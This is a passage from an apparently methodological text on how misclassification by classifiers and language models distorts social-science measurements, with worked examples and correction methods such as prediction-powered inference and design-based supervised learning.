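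Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, tested this on 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. Experts had marked each sentence for 19 values, such as security and achievement. They found stimulation, the value of excitement and novelty, in 6.9 percent of manifesto sentences and 2.1 percent of news sentences, a gap of 4.8 points. The main classifier's labels gave a gap of 8.5 points, and those of Gemma-2-9B, a small language model, put stimulation 3.2 points higher in news than in manifestos. Errors made at the same rates in both kinds of text could not have enlarged or reversed the gap, so each model's error rates must have differed between news and manifestos. The task was hard, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another.

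The classifier gives each sentence a probability for each value, and the researcher chooses the cut-off above which it counts as a "yes". Overall totals depended on this cut-off, which readers of a study seldom see. A lower cut-off raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Yeste and Rosso found 39 percent too few mentions of values with the usual cut-off of 0.5, and 28 percent too many with a cut-off chosen to give the best benchmark score.

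### The label as an explanatory variable

Researchers also use labels to explain something else, such as how many replies a post receives. Suppose that hostile posts receive 10 more replies than other posts on average. Only some of the posts labelled hostile really are, so their average is higher than that of harmless posts by 10 × precision. Some of the posts labelled "not hostile" are hostile too, which raises their average by 10 × the share of negative labels that are wrong. The difference between the two averages is therefore

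measured effect = true effect × (precision + share of negative labels that are right − 1)

The hypothetical classifier that found 80 of 100 hostile posts and wrongly flagged 40 of 900 others has a precision of 67 percent, and 98 percent of its negative labels are correct. These rates give a factor of 0.64, so a true effect of 10 extra replies appears as 6.4. In a forum where only 2 percent of posts are hostile, the same classifier has a precision of 27 percent and the factor falls to 0.26, so the same effect appears as 2.6 replies. A researcher comparing the two forums might conclude that users of the less hostile forum care less about hostility, although the true effect is the same in both.

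The formula holds only if mislabelled posts are typical of the category they really belong to, so it fails when the errors are related to the outcome. In the table, half the posts are popular, and the classifier finds 80 percent of hostile posts, whether popular or not. The "even error" column assumes a false-positive rate of 5 percent for all posts. The last column assumes 15 percent for popular posts and 5 percent for the rest, perhaps because popular posts contain more jokes. Each figure is the percentage of hostile posts that are popular minus the percentage of other posts that are popular.

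| Hostile share of popular posts and of the rest | True difference | Measured with even error | Measured with uneven error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25% and 15%** | +16 | +12 | +21 |
| **20% and 20%** | 0 | 0 | +11 |
| **18% and 22%** | −6 | −5 | +7 |

Coding error that is equal across groups shrinks the difference between them by a quarter or leaves it at zero. Error that is unequal across groups enlarges the difference in the first row, creates one in the second and reverses it in the third.

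TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, found the same effects in simulations, where they knew the true answer. They generated data in which a yes-or-no variable affected an outcome, then replaced the variable with a simulated classifier's labels. When the classifier was 72 percent accurate and its errors were unrelated to the outcome, the estimated effect was much too small. A second classifier was 74 percent accurate but made fewer false positives and more false negatives as the outcome rose, and the estimated effect had the wrong sign. Both classifiers were less accurate than most researchers would accept, so the size of the distortion is not typical.

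TeBlunthuis and colleagues explain that classifier error is certain to hide effects rather than create them only when the error is even and a simple linear regression has one explanatory variable. Many researchers believe that it always makes a study cautious in this way. Error that is even can still mislead once the researcher adds a second variable. Suppose 30 percent of men's posts and 10 percent of women's are hostile, hostile posts receive 10 more replies, and the writer's gender has no effect of its own. To control for hostility, the researcher compares men and women only within the posts labelled hostile. If the classifier has a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent for both, 87 percent of the men's labelled posts are really hostile, compared with 64 percent of the women's. The men's labelled posts would therefore receive about 2.3 more replies on average, which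 the researcher would wrongly attribute to gender.

Even where coding error only shrinks effects, published effects may be too large. If researchers report only significant results, the published estimates from noisy data are mostly ones that chance has inflated. Shrunken effects can also slow a field's progress. Studies have long found that news coverage has small effects on political opinion, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues cite an argument that this may be partly due to errors in coding the news and in people's reports of what they read.

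### Uneven error in image tools

Uneven error is common. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) tested Google's commercial image tool on official portraits of members of the American Congress and on pictures they had posted on Twitter. For the Twitter pictures, at least three paid workers looked at each of 9,250 images and recorded whether they saw men, women or children. The tool rarely reported a person the workers had not seen, but it missed many people they had seen, and it missed women more often than men.

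| Images | Women the tool found | Men the tool found | Measured share of women if the true share were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official portraits** | 75.5% | 85.8% | 47% |
| **Pictures on Twitter** | 25.8% | 45.3% | 36% |

The last column follows from the other two, ignoring the few false positives. A researcher who used this tool to compare portraits with tweets would conclude that women were less visible on Twitter, even if women made up half the people in both.

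The tool was also uneven in how accurately it described pictures of women and men. It labelled about 5 percent of the images that congresswomen posted "girl", compared with 1.5 percent of those that congressmen posted. At least some of this difference probably comes from pictures of the politicians themselves rather than of children, because the tool also labelled official portraits of adult congresswomen "girl". In the portraits, it reported a smile for more than 90 percent of the women and fewer than 25 percent of the men. One of the researchers counted smiles for 91 percent of the women and 86 percent of the men, though many expressions were hard to judge.

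Most of these labels were correct, and the paid workers generally agreed with them, so a check of precision alone would have found little wrong. The problem was the labels the tool left out, which only a check of recall for each gender could reveal. Schwemmer and colleagues found similar patterns in Amazon's and Microsoft's tools. Companies change these products often, and Google has since stopped labelling people as men or women, so the figures describe the tools of that time. A researcher who uses a newer tool has to repeat the check.

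A classifier trained on equal numbers of men and women can still be more accurate for one group than the other. For Pew Research Center's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images*, researchers trained eight classifiers on sets of face photographs that were all the same size and had equal numbers of men and women. Seven of the sets each came from a different collection of photographs, and the eighth mixed all seven collections. The researchers tested the classifiers on new photographs from all the collections. The classifier trained on the mixture was right 87 percent of the time, and the others between 74 and 82 percent. Six of the eight, including the most accurate one, did better on men. The other two did substantially better on women, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

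Overall accuracy can hide differences in accuracy between groups. Pew Research Center points out that a classifier with an accuracy of 76 percent might correctly classify 60 percent of women and 93 percent of men. If half the people in a set of news pictures were women, this classifier would label 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.07 × 0.50, or about 34 percent, of the people as women. A researcher would then report about two men for every woman. A classifier with the same accuracy and the opposite errors would lead the researcher to report about two women for every man.

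### Opposite errors in text classifiers

Text classifiers also make more errors on some kinds of text than on others. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from a sister company of Google, on 448,000 news-site comments that people had also labelled. Perspective agreed with the human labels 92 percent of the time, but it wrongly labelled comments toxic more often when the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. The correlation between its errors and such mentions was only 0.12, yet it changed the results of two regressions. The first predicted whether a comment was toxic, and comments with more likes were slightly less toxic according to Perspective's labels but not according to the human labels. The second predicted whether the writer mentioned race or ethnicity, and with Perspective's labels the researchers could have missed a real relationship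 with likes.

Some websites use the toxicity classifier Perspective to decide which comments to remove. If a researcher studies removals on such a site and also measures toxicity with Perspective, its mistakes help cause the removals. A harmless comment that Perspective flags is more likely to be removed, so toxicity will seem to predict removal better than it does.

Language models can err in opposite directions on the same texts. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, gave three small open models (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen, each with about 7 billion parameters) tweets that people had labelled. The table shows the results with a plain instruction. People had labelled 43.0 percent of the tweets in the hate speech test as hateful, and 67.5 percent of the tweets in the abortion test as opposed to abortion.

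| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets labelled hateful | Measured hateful share (true: 43.0%) | Offensive tweets missed | Measured share against abortion (true: 67.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zephyr** | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 72.9% | 27.9% |
| **Mistral** | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 31.2% | 43.9% |
| **Qwen** | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 26.3% | 43.9% |

Zephyr's estimate of the share of hateful tweets is exactly right, although it missed nearly a third of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged nearly a quarter of the others. These errors cancel out because 43 percent of the tweets are hateful. If only 10 percent were, the same error rates would produce an estimate of 28 percent. A researcher who checked Zephyr only by comparing totals would trust it, then get wrong estimates on material with more or less hate speech.

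All three models labelled too many abortion tweets neutral. Human coders had found that two thirds of the tweets opposed abortion, but no model put the figure above 44 percent, so a one-sided debate looked moderate. Errors in opposite directions can also create false trends. If a team coded last year's tweets with Zephyr and this year's with Mistral, hate speech would seem to rise from 43 to 75 percent even if what people wrote had not changed.

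Kotte links these errors to the training that makes models polite and harmless, which may leave one model reluctant to use harsh labels and another too ready to use them. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the three models differ in many other ways. They are also small and no longer new, and several of the larger models in the studies of cost and accuracy agreed with people much better. A stronger model will usually make fewer errors, but the researcher still has to find out which direction those errors go.

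### Whether errors match across book collections

The comparisons of race in the children's-books study assume that the classifier errs equally often, within each race, in the Mainstream and Diversity collections. If it does, it can still support a comparison between them, even though it labelled race correctly for only 44 percent of a sample of book faces, because such errors can shrink the measured gap but not widen it. For example, if 10 percent of the characters in one collection and 40 percent in the other are Black, the error rates assumed earlier for this classifier (a recall of 60 percent for Black characters and a false-positive rate of 5 percent) give measured shares of 10.5 and 27 percent. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 16.5, but its direction is right.

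There are good reasons to doubt that the classifier makes errors at the same rate in both collections. Award committees choose books partly for their art, and a style that confuses the classifier could be more common in one collection. Google's tool found women 88 percent as often as men in the congressional portraits but only 57 percent as often in the Twitter pictures, although both sets came from the same politicians. Yeste and Rosso tested a correction that assumes the classifier has the same error rates in every group of documents, and it inflated some gaps up to 3.9-fold because the rates differed.

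Large gaps can survive such differences. In the example, the classifier's recall on Black characters in the Diversity books would have to fall from 60 to 19 percent before the measured gap disappeared. Small gaps are much less reliable. If Black characters made up 30 percent of both collections, but recall were 60 percent in one and 50 percent in the other, the measured shares would be 21.5 and 18.5 percent. The Diversity books therefore probably do contain more Black characters, but a difference of a few points between decades or between two similar awards could come from differences in recall alone.

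Even with equal error rates, the study's comparison of skin tones within a race could be distorted, for the reason given earlier. If Black characters averaged an L\* of 45 in both collections and everyone else averaged 60, the faces labelled Black would average about 51 in the collection with fewer Black characters and 47 in the other.

The team could test the assumption by calculating the classifier's error rates separately for each collection, using the 980 faces that research assistants labelled by eye. If half the faces came from each collection, the team could detect a difference of about 6 percentage points in overall accuracy. The comparison would be less precise for Black characters alone, who are only some of the 980, so the team would probably need to label more of them.

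### Errors that link two measurements

Errors can also create a relationship between two variables when a classifier measures both. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 1,401 recordings of 217 small children, about 11,200 hours in all, made with recorders the children wore for most of a day. Software labels each stretch of speech as coming from the child, another child, a woman or a man, and researchers use the counts to study how children learn to talk. The team ran two such programs on the recordings, the commercial standard, LENA, and an open-source alternative, VTC. People had labelled about 28 hours of audio by hand.

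In 6,638 clips of 15 seconds, the human labels showed no correlation between how much the child spoke and how much other children spoke (−0.01). Labels from two programs, VTC and LENA, gave correlations of 0.39 and 0.07. Both programs often mistake one child's voice for another's. When a brother talks, they count some of his speech as the child's, so the two counts rise together even if the child is silent. VTC wrongly attributes speech to a speaker more often than LENA does, which would explain its higher correlation.

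The same mistakes affected estimates of how siblings change the speech children hear. In both programs' labels, children without siblings heard about 40 percent less speech from other children than those with siblings. After the team used the human labels to correct for errors, the figure was about 67 percent, which is more plausible because siblings are the main source of such speech in these homes. Both original estimates were probably wrong even though they matched, so agreement between two classifiers is weak evidence that either is right. For adult speech, the programs' results differed. LENA's labels showed that adults spoke less around children with siblings, while VTC's were compatible with no effect. After correction, both showed a reduction of about 20 percent.

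The corrected figures depend on a statistical model of how the programs err, and there were too few human labels to confirm the figures without it. The human labellers also sometimes disagreed. Even after correction, the two programs disagreed on the link between how much adults spoke in a recording and how much the child spoke. A newer version of VTC makes far fewer errors, so its results need a fresh check.

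### Small error rates in large samples

A classifier that is right about 99 percent of the time can still make a study's confidence intervals unreliable. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simulation of 25,000 items, 54 percent of which belonged to a category. Items in the category had an outcome 2 units higher than the rest, on average. The researchers gave 1.2 percent of the items the wrong label at random, ran the usual regression and repeated the exercise many times. The 95 percent confidence interval should have contained the true value of 2 in 95 percent of the runs but did so in about 5 percent.

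This follows from the shrinkage formula. With these error rates, the factor is about 0.976, so the estimates centre on 1.95 instead of 2. An error of 0.05 would rarely matter by itself, but with 25,000 items the interval reaches only about 0.03 to either side of the estimate, so it usually misses the true value. With 1,000 items the estimate would tend to be further from the true value, but the interval would reach about 0.14 to either side and contain the true value nearly 90 percent of the time.

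Battaglia and colleagues prove that this holds generally for small error rates. The interval has about the right width but the wrong centre. The ratio of the bias to the interval's width is proportional to the share of all items that are false positives, multiplied by the square root of the number of items. A researcher who collects four times as many items would need to halve the share of false positives to keep the interval as trustworthy, and one who collects a hundred times as many would need to cut it to a tenth.

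The team also examined a real classifier that uses the text of online job advertisements to label whether the jobs allow remote work. Compared with the majority label of three paid workers on 4,050 texts, it made 39 false positives and 34 false negatives, or 1.0 and 0.8 percent of the texts. The researchers then used 1.27 million American advertisements from January 2022 to estimate the pay difference between remote and other jobs in each occupation. The average difference, ignoring its direction, was roughly 25 percent with the classifier's labels and 40 percent after a correction for false positives. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used, the correction raised the average effect by 47 percent. Only 17.3 percent of the original estimates fell inside the corrected confidence intervals.

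Such a large change from so few errors is surprising, because the formula gives a factor of 0.95 for the test texts as a whole. The likely reason is that remote work is rare in many occupations. About 28 percent of the test texts advertised remote jobs. If only 2 percent did in some occupation and the false-positive rate were the same, two in five of the jobs labelled remote there would not be remote, and the factor would be about 0.60. The correction appears to assume this equal rate. If the classifier errs less often on advertisements for jobs such as roofing, which seldom mention working from home, the corrected effects are too large. The uncorrected effects are probably still too small, but by less than the 47 percent correction implies.

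Christensen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the earlier paper, summarise it as showing that classifiers with error rates below 1 percent can cause substantial bias. In the job advertisements, false positives and false negatives were each just under 1 percent of the texts but together came to 1.8 percent, so the summary fits only if one counts them separately. Whichever figure one uses, no fixed level of accuracy is good enough for every study, because the harm also depends on how rare the category is and how many items the study has.

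### How often researchers take errors into account

TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained classifiers to label text, more than half of them in communication journals. Ninety percent reported shares or similar figures, 44 percent used the labels as explanatory variables and 40 percent used them as outcomes, so nearly all were open to the distortions described here. Eighty-five percent reported precision, recall or a similar measure, but only 19 percent stated that the classifier's mislabelling might affect the results, and one study corrected for it. The review covers only studies from before language models became common, and it does not show how many of the findings were wrong.

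Precision and recall for a whole collection do not show whether a classifier makes errors at the same rate in each group. For the two equally hostile groups, a paper that pooled the posts would report a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent, which is wrong for both groups. Separate figures for each group would reveal the problem and take little extra coding. If people coded 200 random posts from each group, about 160 in each would be harmless. The classifier would wrongly flag about 8 of these in the first group and 24 in the second, a difference too large to put down to chance.

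## Correcting estimates with a human-coded sample

Separate error rates for each group show whether a classifier has distorted a comparison. The same human labels can also correct the distortion if the coded items are a random subset of the collection. In the early 1990s, economists studying errors in earnings data recognized the value of a small trusted sample. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues adapted the idea to machine-made labels with prediction-powered inference, and Naoki Egami and colleagues did so with design-based supervised learning. In both methods, the classifier labels everything, people label a random subset, and the researcher subtracts the classifier's average error in that subset from its result for the whole collection.

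### Subtracting the average error

Suppose a language model codes 100,000 texts and flags 30 percent as hostile. Human coders then label a random sample of 500 of the texts.

| | Coders: hostile | Coders: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: hostile** | 115 | 40 | 155 |
| **Model: not hostile** | 10 | 335 | 345 |
| **Total** | 125 | 375 | 500 |

In the sample, the model flags 31 percent of the texts and the coders flag 25 percent. The model wrongly flags 8 percent of the sample and misses 2 percent, so it overstates the share by 6 points. It flags 30 percent of the whole collection, so the corrected share is 30 − 6, or 24 percent. Subtracting one point from the coders' 25 percent gives the same figure. That point adjusts for the difference between the 31 percent the model flags in the sample and the 30 percent it flags in the collection.

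The standard error depends on how much the model's error varies from text to text. If a false flag counts as +1, a miss as −1 and a correct label as 0, it is

√((0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06²) / 500) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

The 500 human labels alone would give 25 percent with a standard error of 1.9 points. A researcher without the model would need about 970 human labels to match the corrected estimate's standard error of 1.4 points, so using the model saves about 470 human labels, or five to nine hours of work at the pace of Hartmann's annotators. The corrected 95 percent interval runs from 21.3 to 26.7 percent, compared with 29.7 to 30.3 percent when the model's mistakes are not taken into account.

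Classifying more texts with the model would barely reduce the standard error. With ten million texts it would still be 1.4 points, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 500 texts that people coded. If the model made half as many errors of each kind, the standard error would fall to 1.0.

A poor model can make the corrected estimate less precise than the human labels alone. With 15 percent false flags and 9 percent misses, the standard error would be 2.2 points. Egami and Shin (2026) describe a remedy in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*. The researcher multiplies the model's contribution by a number estimated from the data, where zero leaves only the human labels and one gives the full correction. In the example the best value is about 0.71, so the estimate is 25 + 0.71 × (30 − 31), or 24.3 percent, with a standard error of 1.3 points.

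### Random selection and trusted labels

These methods require no assumption about how or why the classifier errs, but they do require the researcher to choose the sample at random, with known probabilities. If the coders labelled only short or obvious texts, the model would make few mistakes on them and the correction would be too small. The same problem arises if the researcher reuses the texts on which she refined the prompt.

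Texts can have different probabilities of being chosen for hand-coding. If coders labeled 250 of the texts that the model flagged and 250 of those it did not, they would find that about 26 percent of the flagged texts are not hostile and about 3 percent of the others are hostile. The corrected share is 0.30 × 0.74 + 0.70 × 0.03, again about 24 percent, but the standard error falls to 1.1 points for the same amount of reading. The researcher has to account for the unequal probabilities. If she averaged the model's errors over the 500 texts without doing so, she would subtract 11.5 points from the model's 30 percent and report 18.5 percent.

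Design-based supervised learning handles this by giving every text a new value:

new value = model's label + (coder's label − model's label) / probability of selection

The second part applies only to texts that a coder read. With 500 of 100,000 texts chosen at random, the probability of being read is 0.005. A text that nobody read keeps its 0 or 1. When a coder finds an error, a false flag becomes −199 and a miss becomes 200. These values are so large because each error found represents about 200 like it in the collection, and the average over all the texts is exactly 24 percent. Egami's team also uses the human labels to train a second model that predicts the coder's label, often from several classifiers at once. The prediction for each text comes from a version trained without that text, so the model cannot repeat a label it has seen.

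The second condition is that the researcher accepts the human labels as correct, because the correction moves the estimate towards what the coders would have found by reading every text. If 30 percent of the texts were really hostile and the coders had overlooked the sarcastic ones, the correction would have replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. It also can't fix a flawed definition in the codebook, since the coders follow that definition.

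In their lecture *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) conclude that researchers can now have experts write the codebook, settle the hard cases and do the labelling, because people need to code only a few hundred items. Before automation, researchers settled for whatever coding they could afford for a whole collection.

### From shares to regressions

The same subtraction works for a regression. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, explain how to do this when the label is the outcome. The researcher runs the regression on the model's labels, runs it again on the human-coded sample with the model's errors as the outcome, and subtracts the second coefficient from the first.

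In the previous section's example, a classifier labeled 20 percent of posts hostile in one group and 28 percent in another, although the groups were equally hostile. If people code 200 random posts from each group, they will find, on average, that the classifier's estimate is right for the first group and 8 points too high for the second. Subtracting this error reduces the estimated gap from 8 points to zero. The corrected gap's 95 percent interval runs from about −7 to 7 points, whereas the uncorrected interval ran from 6.8 to 9.2. The human labels alone would give an interval of about −8 to 8, so this rather inaccurate classifier adds little precision.

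A label used as an explanatory variable needs a little more work, because the regression depends on the label in more than one place. The solution is to correct each average from which the coefficient is calculated. Suppose that hostile posts receive 15 replies and other posts 5, and take the earlier classifier that found 80 of 100 hostile posts and wrongly flagged 40 of 900 others. Its labels give a difference of 6.4 replies. The calculation uses two averages that involve the label:

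- The share of posts that are hostile is 12 percent by the classifier's labels and 10 percent by the coders'.
- The number of replies to hostile posts, divided by the number of all posts, is 1.4 by the classifier's labels and 1.5 by the coders'.

The researcher subtracts these errors from the classifier's averages for the whole collection. If the collection resembles the sample, hostile posts receive an average of 1.5 / 0.10 = 15 replies. All posts average 6 replies, so the others average (6 − 1.5) / 0.90 = 5. The corrected difference is 10 replies, which is the true difference.

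Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on 10,000 bills from the American Congress. Trained annotators had already sorted these into policy areas such as health and defence, so the team could calculate the right answer to each regression. For each combination of topic, explanatory variable, model and prompt, they drew 1,000 samples of 5,000 bills. In each sample they kept the human labels for only 250 bills and related a bill's topic to facts about its sponsor or the chamber it came from. The table shows how often the 95 percent confidence interval contained the answer from the human labels. "Typical" is the median across a model's combinations, and "poor" is the 5th percentile.

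| Model | Uncorrected, typical | Uncorrected, poor | Corrected, typical | Corrected, poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 82% | 38% | 93% | 91% |
| **GPT-4o** | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

With GPT-4o, the typical regression hardly needed correcting, but some were badly wrong, and a researcher without human labels could not have identified them. The corrected estimates were closer to the truth, on average, than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Samples of 125 bills gave similar results. The tested models are no longer new, and better ones would probably need smaller corrections.

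Ludwig and colleagues also prove that a model's labels can safely replace human ones in every possible study only if they match the human labels on every text. If a study uses a model to predict something, such as whether a bill will pass, they require instead that the model not have seen the researcher's data in training. When they gave GPT-4o half of a bill's description, it sometimes wrote the rest word for word.

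### The price in precision

Corrected estimates can be much less precise than researchers are used to. Dallas Card and colleagues (2022) studied the tone of more than 200,000 congressional speeches on immigration spanning 140 years. At least two people labelled each of 3,643 passages as favourable to immigrants, neutral or hostile, and a classifier trained on those labels coded the rest. The classifier was right about 65 percent of the time.

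Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, used these data to estimate the difference in tone between the parties. The standard error was 0.003 when the classifier's labels were treated as correct and 0.020 after the correction, nearly seven times as large. The uncorrected labels had also exaggerated the gap between the parties. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of human labels, bringing it back to 0.003 would take about 44 times as many, or some 160,000, and with that many the classifier would hardly be needed.

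Nakamura recovers some of the lost precision by using information about how the coding was done. If coders see only the words of a speech and not the speaker's party, then any connection between party and their labels must come from the words. A neural network condenses each speech into the few features that help predict the coder's label and the party, and the estimate uses only those. This cut the standard error by about a third, as much as more than doubling the number of human labels would have. In simulations, the method did better than the usual correction except where the classifier was already more than 90 percent accurate.

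The coders in this study agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.5, so their labels are a weak benchmark. When two or more people have labelled each text, Nakamura's method can also correct for their mistakes, provided that mistakes are equally likely whatever the text contains. This assumption is doubtful for tone, since coders probably make more mistakes on ambiguous speeches than on plain ones.

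### Borrowing labels from another collection

Sometimes nobody can label a random subset of the researcher's own items, but another dataset has labels. Christensen and colleagues mention a study in which Bursztyn and colleagues inferred the race of charitable donors from their names. Bursztyn's team measured its classifier's accuracy on North Carolina voter records, which list people's self-reported ethnicity but not their donations.

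Christensen's team shows how to correct a regression using only the error rates from such an outside sample. The researcher simulates many datasets in which each item has a true label and a machine label, with mistakes as frequent as in the outside sample. Running the regression on the simulated machine labels shows how far the mistakes shift the estimate, and the researcher adjusts the real estimate by that amount. Ordinary resampling, which redraws rows from the original data, does not work here because it treats the machine labels as correct and so does not simulate their mistakes.

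The corrected estimate depends on what stays the same between the two collections. Dell and Rambachan distinguish two assumptions. The first is that recall and the false-positive rate carry over, and the second is that precision and the share of negative labels that are correct carry over. Suppose half the posts in the outside sample are hostile, and the classifier has a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent there. It flags 12.5 percent of the posts in a new collection. Under the first assumption, 10 percent of the new posts are hostile, since (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) is 0.10. Under the second, 94 percent of the flagged posts and 17 percent of the others are hostile, as in the outside sample, so 27 percent of all the new posts are hostile.

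Both assumptions can hold only if the category is equally common in the two collections or the classifier is perfect, so the researcher has to choose between them. Dell and Rambachan suggest starting from the first assumption when what is being measured produces the signal, as when a burnt field changes the light that a satellite records. They suggest the second when the signal only helps to predict what is being measured, as phone records help to predict poverty. Hostility is in the words that a text classifier reads, which favours the first assumption, but Yeste and Rosso's results on news articles and manifestos showed that error rates can differ a good deal between kinds of text. Either way, the researcher is relying on an assumption that she could have tested with a human-coded random sample from her own collection.

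### Correction without trusted labels

For some concepts, researchers may not trust any coder's label enough to treat it as the truth. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) gives media slant and emotion in political speech as examples, and presents a method that needs no human labels. The method relies on an old idea from economics, that two noisy measurements of the same thing can be used to correct each other if their errors are unrelated.

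Suppose a model gives each speech a score, and random error accounts for a third of the variation in the scores. A regression on the scores will then show only two thirds of the true effect. With a second score that has its own, unrelated error, the researcher can calculate

corrected effect = covariance(second score, outcome) / covariance(second score, first score)

Both covariances reflect only the true value, which is all the two scores share, so the shrinkage disappears. To get the second score, which economists call an instrument, the researcher splits the documents at random into two halves and gives each document the score of the most similar document in the other half.

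The method removes only random error. Canen and Enamorado assume that a model's errors average zero for any given text and are unrelated from one document to another. A model that takes sarcasm literally breaks both assumptions, and matching makes the problem worse because it is likely to pair sarcastic speeches with each other. Yes-or-no labels don't fit the method either, since their errors cannot average zero. In simulations with 20,000 documents, a moderate amount of noise and a true effect of −2, the method reduced the typical error of the estimate from 0.68 to 0.17 when the model's errors were unrelated, but only from 1.01 to 0.92 when all the documents shared a source of error.

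Canen and Enamorado then re-analysed two published studies. One, by Ash, Krümmel and Slapin, had scored 544,000 speeches in German state parliaments by how much their topics resembled those of women's speeches, and found that higher-scoring speeches drew fewer reactions. The correction changed the estimated effect on applause from −0.100 to −0.138 and the effect on interjections from −0.162 to −0.216. Canen and Enamorado report in their introduction that most effects grew by 50 to 100 percent, but in their results seven of the eleven estimates grew by between 33 and 61 percent, and the effect on whether a speech drew any reaction barely changed.

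The second study, by Lin, measured the political risk facing Chinese firms by the share of investors' questions that concerned politics. It found that firms facing more risk spent more on fighting poverty after the government launched a campaign in 2015. The correction raised the estimate from 0.016 to 0.021. It also raised the standard error from 0.003 to 0.007, partly because half the data were used to make the instrument, so the corrected interval easily includes the original estimate. One would expect larger effects after removing random error, but neither study has a trusted answer for checking the corrected estimates.

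Egami and Shin use three or more imperfect measures of the same items, such as labels from three different language models. With three yes-or-no labels, an item can receive eight patterns of answers. The frequencies of the patterns add up to one, so they supply seven independent facts. There are also seven unknowns: the true share of the category, and the recall and false-positive rate of each model. If the models' errors are unrelated once the true label is known, the researcher can solve for all seven. She then replaces each label with

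(label − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For a model with a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, a "yes" becomes 1.27 and a "no" becomes −0.07. These values average exactly 1 over the items in the category and 0 over the rest. Egami and Shin's full estimator combines the values from several models, which makes it less sensitive to errors in the estimated rates.

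The method's weak point is its assumption that the models' errors are unrelated. Suppose 20 percent of posts are hostile, a quarter of those are sarcastic, and all three models treat the sarcastic ones like harmless posts. The models' answers would show the same patterns as if 15 percent of posts were hostile, so the method would report 15 percent. Adding a fourth model provides enough extra data to test the assumption, but the test would not detect the problem if the fourth model also missed the sarcasm.

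Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Dell and Rambachan cite a comparison of 349 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more. In their own tests on the congressional bills and the immigration speeches, Dell and Rambachan also found strongly related errors, both between models and between prompts for the same model. For this reason, Ludwig and colleagues reject using one prompt as an instrument for another.

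Egami and Shin's assumption is weaker than the one these tests reject. It requires the models' errors to be unrelated only among texts that are alike in measured ways, such as length, style and difficulty. Egami and Shin re-analysed 1,412 online complaints about Chinese officials, which experts had coded for accusations of wrongdoing, and estimated how such accusations affected whether officials passed a complaint upwards.

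| Method | Estimated effect | 95% intervals containing the experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert labels for all complaints** | −1.04 | Does not apply |
| **One language model, uncorrected (three models)** | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15% to 57% |
| **Three language models, corrected without human labels** | −0.84 | 86% |
| **Design-based supervised learning, 500 expert labels** | −1.28 | 98% |

The method without human labels was much better than no correction, but its intervals missed the true value about three times as often as they should. Taking a majority vote among models does not replace the correction. In a simulation that satisfied the assumption, the interval from a three-model vote contained the true value less than 2 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the corrected estimate.

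Chen, Rambachan and Tamer propose the more cautious approach of reporting a range of effects. The researcher sets limits on how accurate the models are and how often they err together, guided by published tests of the models, and calculates the smallest and largest effects consistent with those limits. She can then say how much worse the models would have to perform than in those tests before her conclusion failed. Dell and Rambachan still consider a random human-coded sample the cleanest design, and Egami and Shin recommend collecting even a small one when the assumption about errors is in serious doubt.

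### Dropping the items a model is unsure about

A cheaper approach is to keep only the labels in which the model reports high confidence. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) tried this in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, using about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. GPT-5 nano scored each sentence on a scale from favouring lower rates to favouring higher ones, and they estimated how the committee's stance changed with inflation. The coefficient was 0.0855 with human labels and 0.0477 with the model's labels. Keeping only the sentences for which the model reported confidence above 90 out of 100 lowered the model's coefficient to 0.0261, further from the human result. The regression covers only 37 documents and the model is small, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

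One reason for the failure is that a model's stated confidence is a poor indicator of its accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared the two for eight models on 14 concepts, including formality and politeness, and counted a score as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human one. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 34 to 54 percentage points across the models. GPT-5 mini's ranking of the texts was closest to the human ranking, but its gap was 47 points. Rescaling the confidence scores with human-labelled examples often brought the gap below 3 points, but mostly by giving nearly every item the same confidence, which made the scores useless for filtering.

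Dropping the items that a model labels with low confidence would distort a measured share even if the confidence scores were accurate and every remaining label were right, because those items differ from the rest. Dropping the posts that a model refuses to label distorts the share in the same way.

Confidence scores are more useful for choosing which items people should code. A researcher can give low-confidence items a higher chance of entering the human-coded sample, and then weight by those chances as in the example with 250 flagged and 250 unflagged texts. Every item needs some chance of selection, or the coders would never find the mistakes the model made with high confidence.

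## How the choice of model and prompt can decide the result

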